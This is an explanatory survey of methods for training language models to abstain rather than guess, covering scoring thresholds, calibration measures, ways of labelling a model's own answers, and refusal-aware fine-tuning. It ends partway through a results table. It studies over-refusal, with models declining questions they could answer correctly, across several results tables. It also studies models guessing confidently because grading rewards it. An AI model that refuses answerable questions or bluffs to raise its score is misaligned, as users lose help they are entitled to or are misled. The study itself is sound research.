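# Training language models on their own answers so that they abstain when they should, and what goes wrong when the training is repeated

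## Why models guess, and how their own answers can be used to teach them not to

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the text so far. In pretraining, developers fit the model's predictions to a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust it with worked examples and rewards so that it answers questions and follows instructions. The finished model will usually answer a factual question even if its training didn't equip it to answer correctly. When the answer is plausible, confident and false, researchers call it a hallucination. Instead of guessing, a model can abstain, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know", because its answer would probably be wrong.

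Some methods use a model's own answers to teach it to abstain. Developers ask the model many questions, grade its answers, and train it to keep answering where it did well and to decline where it did badly. This is a form of self-training, which means training a model on its own outputs. It can cause over-refusal, where the model abstains on questions it would have answered correctly, and repeating the training causes further problems.

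### Why guessing pays

Some of the guessing starts in pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the lead author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model can't work out a birthday it has never seen from patterns in language, but sentences about births nearly always contain a date, so a model that imitates them well supplies one. The paper shows that, for such arbitrary facts, a pretrained model whose probabilities match its training text will hallucinate at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear there exactly once. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model will give false answers for at least roughly a fifth of birthdays. This lower bound holds even when the training text contains no errors and many admissions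 of ignorance.

Post-training could in principle remove the habit of guessing that models acquire in pretraining, since a program that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how they are graded. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If the chance of being right is p, a guess earns p points on average and an abstention earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero, even if it is only 1 in 365. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies on a ten-point scale, and its instructions could place an abstention below a fair answer that contains factual errors. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so training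 favors guessing even if nobody intends it to.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the argument and shows the effect on two OpenAI models. The test was SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
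| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini had the higher accuracy, although it gave well over three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. The researchers then told both models that only right answers would count and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. The extra guesses added about 6 right answers and about 56 wrong ones per hundred questions. GPT-5-mini had therefore mostly been right to abstain, even though abstaining had lowered its accuracy score.

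### The answer threshold

The usual remedy is to charge for mistakes. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and an abstention scores 0. With a chance p of being right, answering has an expected score of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

This is above zero, the value of abstaining, exactly when p is greater than

t* = λ / (1 + λ).

That value is the answer threshold. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, credit it to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. With λ = 3 the threshold is 3/4, or 0.75. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 on average, and the model does better to abstain. An answer with a 90% chance scores 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5 and a penalty of 9 puts it at 0.9, while no penalty at all gives a threshold of zero,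 which is right-or-wrong grading again. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold. Its own formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.)

Researchers write the same scoring rule in different ways. Kalai and colleagues give 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 − t, 0 and −t for the same outcomes. Shifting and rescaling the scores turns one version into the other and leaves the threshold at t.

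The rule only helps a model that has a usable estimate of p. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the scoring rule written into each question. All four abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every one of them scored below the zero it would have earned by answering "I don't know" to every question. These models are several releases old now, but any model can respond to the penalty for an error and still misjudge how likely the error is.

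### Measuring abstention and confidence

There are several measures of that misjudgement, and they can give very different results for the same model. For example, a hypothetical model might answer ten questions and attach a confidence to each answer.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (%) | 98 | 96 | 94 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 84 | 82 | 80 |
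| Right? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Here the model answered all ten and got six wrong, so coverage is 100% and selective risk is 60%.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The invented model's average confidence is 89% and its accuracy is 40%, so it is badly overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this mismatch by sorting answers into confidence bins and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. The five answers with at least 90% confidence have an average confidence of 94% and an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 14 points. The other five have an average confidence of 84% and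 are all wrong, a gap of 84 points. The two bins are the same size, so the ECE is the simple average of the two gaps, 0.49.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four right and six wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs, and only one is out of order, because wrong answer D has higher confidence than right answer E. The AUROC is therefore 23/24, or 0.96, so the model ranks its answers almost perfectly even though its confidence is a very poor estimate of how often they are right.

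The difference matters when someone sets a threshold. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. Its reported confidence is above 75% on every question, so it answers them all, getting four right and six wrong for a score of 4 − 18 = −14. With a cut-off of 93%, it answers only A, B and C, for a coverage of 30%, a selective risk of zero and a score of +3, with one over-refusal, E. The model's knowledge hasn't changed, and anyone with a few marked answers could have found the better cut-off.

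Poor ranking cannot be fixed so easily. A second model that gave the same ten answers, each with 40% confidence, would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, and no cut-off could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and ranking. Lower is better, and the second model scores 0.24 to the first's 0.44, even though only the first model's confidence can be used to decide which answers to keep.

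### How often leading models guess today

The most useful running record comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, written with the help of an automated question generator. The models had no search tools and were told to answer only if confident, since abstaining was better than being wrong. The benchmark's index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and a confidence threshold of 50% for answering.

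In late 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the best accuracy at 39% but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Jackson and colleagues define that rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get fully right, so it differs from selective risk. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 failed to get 61 fully right and answered about 49 of those wrongly.

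Scores have risen a great deal since. In October 2026 the company moved to a revised set of 3,000 questions and dropped those that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on this harder set, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference is about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions, which gives a selective risk of roughly 13%.

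Most of that gain seems to come from knowing more, though. Out of every hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 right and about 12 wrong, and abstains on the rest. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions it doesn't get right, is therefore about 57%. The same calculation gives about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus in 2025. The question sets differ, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but they are not evidence that the best-scoring model has become more willing to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Its margin also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If it behaved the same way under a penalty of 9, it would score about 79 − 108 = −29.

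Artificial Analysis reports much lower hallucination rates for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, at 4% each. Neither is among the top three on net score, where third place is 64, so each answers at most about 65% of questions correctly. They may know less than Claude Fable 5.2, and they may also decline questions they would have got right. We can't tell which from the published scores, because measuring over-refusal requires making the model answer anyway, as the SimpleQA researchers did with GPT-5-mini. A model can easily get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly everything. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model with the third-lowest rate (8%), presumably declines many questions.

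Headline scores have also started to take hallucination into account. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall ranking of models now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on these questions and 5% to avoiding hallucination. Another 10% still goes to a version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, which gives no credit for abstaining.

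### Using the model's own answers

A model's own answers can help show which of them to trust. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every question twice and then judge whether the two answers were consistent. If they were not, the system abstained. For GPT-5, with no scoring rule in the prompt, wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 per hundred questions and right answers from 49 to 42. Losing those right answers is worthwhile at almost any penalty for wrong ones. But the method takes three calls to the model for each question and leaves the model itself as prone to guessing as before, which training tries to change.

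The basic cycle runs as follows:

1. Sample: put a large set of questions to the model and collect one or more answers to each.
2. Label: mark each answer, by comparing it with a reference answer from outside the model, by checking whether the samples agree, or by reading off the model's confidence.
3. Build targets: decide what the model should produce next time, such as its own answer where the marks were good and "I don't know" where they were bad.
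4. Train the model on those targets, or use the marks as rewards.
5. Perhaps repeat, with fresh answers from the newly trained model.

Terven and colleagues ran one round of this with Qwen3-14B, an open model of modest size. They sampled four answers to each of 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and labelled all 8,000 answers by exact match with the reference answers. They then trained a separate copy of the model to predict "True" or "False" from the question and answer alone. The system showed an answer only if its predicted chance of being right cleared the threshold. Exact match makes labelling easy but imperfect, since it marks a correct answer wrong when the reference list lacks that wording.

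The answers used in training have to come from the model being trained, because the line between what a model can answer reliably and what it cannot, its knowledge boundary, differs from one model to the next. In the 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and Claude 4.5 Haiku 16%. If a developer trained GPT-5 to decline every question Haiku failed, GPT-5 would learn to refuse at least 23% of all the questions, ones it had been getting right. Labels based on GPT-5's answers would train Haiku to guess on questions whose answers it does not know. Training can also move the boundary, so labels from the first round may no longer fit the model that enters the second.

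Training models on their own answers predates chatbots. In pseudo-labelling, a classifier learns from a few labelled examples, labels many more itself, and then trains on those labels. In 2020, Eric Arazo and colleagues, working on image recognition, described the method's main hazard, which they called confirmation bias. The network fits its own mistaken labels, grows more confident in them, and becomes harder to correct.

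## Labelling the model's answers by correctness, agreement or confidence

The confirmation bias that Arazo describes begins with a mistaken label, so the source of the labels matters. Developers can label an answer by comparing it with a reference answer, by checking whether the model's other samples agree with it, or by measuring the model's confidence. The measure of confidence can be the probability the model gave to its own words or its own verdict on whether the answer is true. Of these sources, only a reference answer adds information from outside the model.

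An invented example shows how much the labels can differ. A developer samples ten answers to each of three questions. For the capital of Australia, the model answers "Canberra" seven times and "Sydney" three times. For the hottest planet, it answers "Mercury" nine times and "Venus", the correct answer, once. For the birthday of a little-known chemist, it gives ten different dates, all wrong.

| Source of label | Capital of Australia | Hottest planet | Chemist's birthday |
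|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of ten | 7: answer | 1: decline | 0: decline |
| Largest group of matching answers | 7: answer | 9: answer | 1: decline |
| Mean token log-probability | −0.36: answer | −0.11: answer | −1.15: decline |
| The model's own verdict, P(True) | 0.80: answer | 0.85: answer | 0.30: decline |

The two counts use a cut-off of five out of ten. For log-probability, the developer declines the lowest-scoring third of the questions. P(True) can't be calculated from the counts, so the last row uses made-up values and a cut-off of 0.5.

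Checking against the reference answers catches the mistake about Mercury, while the other three methods would train the model to keep making it. A stricter cut-off wouldn't help. If the developer required eight matching answers out of ten, the model would learn to decline the question about Australia, which it usually gets right, and would still answer "Mercury".

### Comparing answers with a reference

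Correctness labels usually take the most work to produce. Someone has to supply a reference answer for every question. The developer then samples several answers from the model, grades each one, and uses the share that are right to estimate how often the model gets the question right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question from Anthropic models. If 20 of the 30 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 copies labelled "I don't know" into the training set, which preserved the estimate of two-thirds.

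Refusal-aware tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong, often needs a yes-or-no label instead. A cut-off then turns sampling noise into wrong labels. Suppose the model gets a question right 40% of the time, and the developer labels it "answer" if at least five of ten samples are right. The chance of that is

P(5 or more right) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(10−k), summed from k = 5 to 10, ≈ 0.37.

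So more than a third of such questions get the label "answer", even though the model usually gets them wrong. If the developer labelled the same question again with ten fresh samples, the two labels would differ about 46% of the time. Noise also causes the opposite error, and a question the model gets right 60% of the time fails the test about 17% of the time. Questions far from the cut-off are mislabelled much less often. One that the model gets right 10% of the time passes about once in 600 tries.

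Extra samples help, but slowly. With a cut-off of half, the 40% question still passes about 18% of the time with 30 samples and 3% of the time with 100.

Another option is to move the cut-off. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method that samples five answers and adds an "I don't know" marker to the training target only if all five are wrong. This makes the marker less likely on questions the model sometimes gets right, but it also leaves many guesses unmarked. A question the model answers correctly 20% of the time goes unmarked about two times in three.

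A high share of right answers doesn't always reflect knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give an example, which they credit to Owain Evans, of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four.

### Grading errors

More samples reduce sampling noise but don't correct a grader that makes the same mistake every time. One example is exact match, the grader that needs the least compute. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, checked it against human judgement on 141 answers from two models. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 right answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Terven and colleagues, who trained their answer checker on exact-match labels, found the same kind of error when they audited their results. Of 62 responses that exact match had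 marked wrong, 40 were right, 19 wrong and 3 unclear. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of case, so these counts don't give an overall error rate.

In abstention training, these errors all turn questions the model can answer into examples of questions it should decline. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* graded the same kind of samples from Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, in three ways: exact match, ROUGE (a measure of overlap in wording) and a language model acting as judge. The share of questions with no answer marked right in five samples varied a great deal between the three methods.

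| Grader | HaluEval (general) | MedQA (medicine) | SciQ (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 67% | 88% | 40% |
| ROUGE | 50% | 80% | 26% |
| Language-model judge | 48% | 67% | 14% |

On SciQ, exact match would produce almost three times as many "I don't know" targets as the judge from the same model's answers. The judge was also the most accurate grader, agreeing with a human annotator on 93% to 94% of answers, compared with 82% to 84% for ROUGE and 63% to 71% for exact match, though there was only one annotator. After training on exact-match labels, the model added a needless "I don't know" to 19% of its correct answers on SciQ, compared with 4% after training on the judge's labels. The same judge graded this test, which probably makes its labels look somewhat better than they are.

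The damage can be worse in reinforcement learning. *TruthRL* (2025) rewards a model for right answers and scores abstaining above a wrong answer. It reports that the model abstained on the vast majority of questions when a simple rule replaced the language-model grader.

ROUGE can also be too lenient. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE with human judgement on 200 answers and finds that ROUGE missed many hallucinations. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE and a language-model judge disagreed.

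Language-model judges that see only the list of reference answers tend to mark down right answers that are missing from it. Feng and colleagues collected 26 answers that were wrong according to a dataset's reference-based labels but factually right according to human annotators. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges that also had retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. Their own grader, FactForm, accepts answers that match the reference and checks the rest against a short note of evidence, which a model compiles from Wikipedia without seeing the answer. On new answers, FactForm took an average of 0.08 off the score of a right answer, while three judges that saw only the references took off 0.16 to 0.20. However, one of those three was stricter than FactForm with wrong answers.

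A judge may also ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced true references with wrong ones and asked 13 models whether an answer matched the reference supplied. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% for GPT-4o, but only from 97.6% to 95.3% for GPT-5. It dropped to 49.3% for the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B and 85.2% for the reasoning version, so the problem looks much smaller in models that reason first.

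Ignoring a false reference can be useful, since some references are out of date. A greater risk to self-training is a judge that shares the model's false belief and accepts its wrong answer. The results on this risk are fairly reassuring, since on questions where a judge's own answer differed from the true reference, judges were about as accurate when given the true reference as when given their own answer instead.

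### Agreement among samples

Agreement labels replace the reference answer with a comparison among the samples. The main difficulty is deciding which answers match, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by sampling ten answers and using a second model to test whether each answer implies another. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, the semantic entropy of the question is

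SE = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the share of samples in group c. It is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they scatter. Seven answers of "Canberra" and three of "Sydney" give −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61. Ten different birthdays give ln 10, or 2.30. Nine answers of "Mercury" and one of "Venus" give 0.33, the lowest of the three.

Semantic entropy is still a useful signal. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy based on exact wording. These were open models from 2023, such as LLaMA 2.

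The method needs ten generated answers per question, which it then has to group. It compares each new answer in both directions with one member of every existing group, which takes 18 checks if all ten answers match and up to 90 if they all differ. The grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples gave "1998" while others gave "1 October 1998". The method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

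The result also depends on temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. *HACK* (2025) reports that Mistral models gave more wrong answers with high certainty, measured by semantic entropy, at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Lowering the temperature can therefore produce more agreement, and more "answer" labels, without changing what the model knows.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, label each answer separately, using a simpler count. They draw ten samples, group them by meaning, and reward the model for marking an answer "sure" if its group has at least five members and "unsure" otherwise. They add a separate reward for matching a reference answer, because a model could otherwise get the full confidence reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

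### Token probability and the model's own verdict

The cheapest label needs only one answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, measure confidence as the average log-probability of the m tokens in the answer to question q:

s(q) = (1/m) Σ log p(token i, given q and the earlier tokens).

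Scores closer to zero mean more confidence. If "Canberra" and "Mercury" are single tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, they score ln 0.7 = −0.36 and ln 0.9 = −0.11. A four-token birthday with an overall probability of 0.01 scores ln 0.01 ÷ 4 = −1.15. Without averaging over tokens, long answers would score lower just for being long, though Farquhar and colleagues say the adjustment has little theoretical justification.

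The typical error in labelling answers by token probability is to mistake uncertainty about wording for uncertainty about the answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) gives the example of a model that divides its probability among "St", "Saint" and other ways to begin the same name, so it may be sure of the name and still get a low score. Refusals cause the opposite problem. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to decline produces "I don't know" with high confidence, which makes its refusals look like confident right answers. Anyone who labels a second round of answers this way has to set the refusals aside first.

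P(True) is the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. In the version Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model is given the question and its proposed answer, and chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability it gives to "(A)" is the label. This takes one short extra call. Without worked examples, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Showing the model five of its own samples first improved the results on short-answer tasks, and 20 worked examples improved the calibration. The models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models.

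More recent results are similar. Terven and colleagues measured P(True) on Qwen3-14B and found an AUROC of 0.78 on TriviaQA but only 0.65 on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. The raw probabilities were much worse than the ranking. Their Brier score on TriviaQA, where lower is better, was 0.314, while a model that always said 50% would have scored 0.25. Adjusting the probabilities using 500 labelled answers improved the score to 0.189. So P(True) can rank answers without references, but a developer who wants the model to answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right still needs some correctness labels to set that threshold.

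### Can free labels replace correctness labels?

Asaria and colleagues tested this directly in August 2026. They had six open models, three Llama and three Qwen3, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, answer short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Many of the PopQA questions are about obscure people and things. The researchers used 700 questions for development and another 700 for testing, and no person or thing appeared in both sets. The average log-probability of an answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86.

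They then fine-tuned each model in two ways. The label-free version learned to answer "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest log-probability and to repeat its own answer to the rest. The labelled version learned to answer "I'm not sure" wherever string matching had marked the original answer wrong. The researchers adjusted the label-free version's cut-off so that both versions answered roughly the same share of test questions. Gemma 2 27B, a model from neither family, graded the answers. The table gives the selective risk of each version.

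| Model | Before training | Labelled | Label-free | Coverage, label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

Both kinds of training cut the risk sharply, and their 95% intervals overlapped on every model. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers without any abstention made little difference. Giving the doubtful questions extra weight without teaching the model to decline them also made little difference in a smaller test with 250 questions. The benefit therefore seems to come from declining the doubtful questions, and free labels identified those questions well enough to be useful.

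This does not show that the two kinds of label are equally good, because the study could easily have missed a real difference. At 8% coverage, Qwen3-1.7B answered only about 56 of the 700 test questions, so a 95% interval around its 28.6% risk extends roughly 12 points either way. The intervals also leave out the variation between training runs, since the researchers trained each version only once. An earlier result from 250 questions had put one estimate at 69%, but it did not appear again in the larger test. Asaria and colleagues say they failed to detect a difference, and they suggest a formal test of equivalence as the next step.

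The comparison also favored the label-free method in some ways. Coverage was only roughly equal. The labelled models answered about 15% to 50% of questions and the label-free models 8% to 38%, and a model that answers fewer, easier questions tends to make fewer mistakes. String matching probably gave the labelled version some wrong labels. The label-free version's coverage was also set using the labelled version's, whereas a developer with no labels would have to guess how many questions the model should decline.

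Low coverage also means the models gave up many right answers. If Llama-3.1-8B answered nearly everything before training, it got about 55 questions in a hundred right and 45 wrong. After label-free training it got about 32 right and 6 wrong, so it now declines about 23 that it used to get right. Under the scoring rule with a penalty of λ for each error, this is still an improvement if λ is above about 0.6.

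An and Xu also compared correctness labels with two kinds of uncertainty label, using two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They scored each method on a combined measure of answering what the original model got right and declining what it got wrong. On Pararel, the dataset used for training, correctness labels scored 82.7 against 70.1 and 76.5 for the Qwen model, and 79.0 against 75.2 and 76.6 for the Llama model. On datasets the models hadn't trained on, correctness labels did best on TriviaQA, but at least one kind of uncertainty label did better on NQ and SciQ. The two studies suggest that free labels are a reasonable substitute when references are scarce, and that correctness labels may still be better for questions like those in the training set.

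### Errors the model makes consistently

Asaria and colleagues worried most about answers that were wrong but confident. They report that the model got 39% of all items wrong, and that for 36% of all items the wrong answer's confidence was too high for the method to flag it. They don't state the cut-off behind these figures, but it must have let through far more answers than the one in the table, where wrong answers made up only about 2% to 7% of all questions. The label-free recipe uses such answers as training targets, so it trains the model on its own mistakes.

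A better cut-off can't solve this. Suppose the model in the invented example also gave nine matching answers to a fourth question, and they were right. The counts would be the same as for the question about the hottest planet, so any rule based on agreement would give both questions the same label. Token probability and P(True) can in principle distinguish the two, but only if the model's confidence happens to be lower when it is wrong.

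In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often that happens. They called an error self-consistent if the model's standard answer was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning as that answer. They then tested how well different signals separated right answers from these errors, and from errors that varied between samples. The ranges below are AUROCs across four models and two datasets. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations for answers labelled right or wrong.

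| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Trained probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy almost inevitably does badly on these errors, since the researchers selected them for perfect agreement among the model's answers. P(True), the model's own verdict on an answer, is still somewhat informative. But no label drawn from the model alone can reliably identify an error that the model makes consistently.

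How common these errors are depends on the model and the questions. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* finds that, across nine models, the right answer still had at least a 20% probability when the model settled on its answer in 16% to 47% of wrong outputs. Repeated sampling has a fair chance of exposing such errors. But *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave identical answers in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the cases in which all samples agreed were wrong. Errors that reflect popular misconceptions are especially hard to detect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a test built around such misconceptions.

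Tan and colleagues compared Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that errors that vary between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. As models improve, checking for agreement could therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors. These were 2024 models, and the trend may not hold for current ones.

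The remedy is information from outside the model. In *Position* (2026), Pres, Li and colleagues argue for training models to be consistent with themselves, often without reference answers, but note that checking confidence against correctness still requires an outside source of truth. In a related theoretical result, *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a detector that learns only from true statements typically can't learn to recognize false ones, but can if it is also given labelled false statements.

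A second model can supply some of the missing information, because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues added a probe that read a second model's activations while that model processed the first model's answer, and the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Those probes also learned from answers graded against references, so the developer still needs some correctness labels.

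## Fine-tuning on answer-or-decline examples, and why it causes over-refusal

A label records whether the model should answer a question, but training also needs a response for the model to imitate. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer pairs each question with a target response and adjusts the model to make that response more likely. Refusal-aware tuning does this with a mixture of answers and refusals:

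1. Split the questions by label into those the model should answer and those it should decline.
2. Write the targets. A question to answer gets the reference answer or one of the model's own correct answers. For a question to decline, the developer replaces the answer with "I don't know", or keeps it and adds a warning.
3. Choose the mix, meaning how many examples of each sort to include.
4. Fine-tune the model, usually for one to three passes, scoring it on the response and not on the question.

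With the correctness labels from the invented example, the training target for the capital of Australia would remain "Canberra". The targets for the hottest planet and the chemist's birthday would both be "I don't know", even though one of the model's ten answers to the planet question was "Venus", which is correct.

Later researchers most often compare their methods with *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). *R-Tuning* had each model answer every training question once. In the main version, the training target was always the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In another version, the target for each question the model had got wrong was one of 16 phrases, such as "It is impossible to know."

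Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used stricter labels in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They sampled ten answers to each question from the model and used one as the training target only if all ten were right. For every other question, the target was the same fixed refusal.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used a similar step in training Llama 3. Meta took snippets of pretraining text and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one. Meta then sampled the model's answers and had Llama 3 grade them against the snippet, so nobody had to write reference answers by hand. When the answers to a question were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to serve as the training target.

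### What to put in place of a guess

A fixed "I don't know" is easy to recognize and count, but it gives the user no other information. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) compared it with training targets that include more information about how often the model is right.

| Target | Unknown questions declined | Known questions declined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
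| Confidence as a number | 61.1% | 12.4% | 69.8% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| One target per sample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The last method turns a question that the model gets right six times in ten into six training examples with answers and four with refusals. It led the model to decline the most unknown questions but also caused the most over-refusal. Expressing confidence in words seems to offer the best trade-off. Compared with plain refusals, it raised the refusal rate by 11 points on unknown questions and by less than one point on known questions.

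A model can also give a reason for refusing. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, distinguishes refusals that cite missing evidence, a false premise or an ambiguous reference from safety refusals and generic ones. A stated reason helps the user, who can send a sharper photo if the first was too blurred. But a correctness label shows only that the model's answer was wrong, so a developer who wants truthful reasons needs another way to find out why it was wrong. The study also counts a hedged answer as an answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues count "I am unsure" as a refusal, so refusal rates from different papers may not be comparable.

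Sometimes the best training target would be a clarifying question. If someone asks when the Winter Olympics ended, ten samples might give several dates, each correct for a different year. Labels based on agreement among the samples would mark the question as unknown, and a reference answer for one year would mark most of the samples wrong. Neither R-Tuning nor the method of Cheng and colleagues separates such questions from those the model can't answer, so both would train the model to decline when it should ask which year the user means.

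### Weighting examples by how well the model knows them

Yes-or-no labels also hide differences in how well the model knows an answer. The method in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, which adds an "I don't know" marker when all five sampled answers are wrong, also uses the share k of right samples to decide how much each example counts in training:

w = (5k + 1) / 6.

A question the model never gets right has a weight of 1/6, and one it always gets right has a weight of 1. The target is always the reference answer, followed by any marker.

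On Llama 3.2-3B, this weighting roughly halved the share of right answers that were needlessly marked, compared with weighting every example equally. The share fell from 22% to 11% on HaluEval, from 42% to 22% on MedQA and from 8% to 4% on SciQ. With R-Tuning, which used the same marker, the shares were 50%, 75% and 44%.

However, the knowledge-weighted model also missed many more errors. It marked 56%, 51% and 22% of its wrong answers on the three datasets, while R-Tuning marked 90%, 90% and 74%. The table converts the published rates into counts of unmarked answers per hundred questions, since a user would take unmarked answers at face value. The last row is for a variant that gives the marker instead of an answer. Its count of wrong answers is calculated from its accuracy and the paper's combined score.

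| Training | HaluEval | MedQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, marker after the answer | 15 right, 7 wrong | 5 right, 8 wrong | 36 right, 9 wrong |
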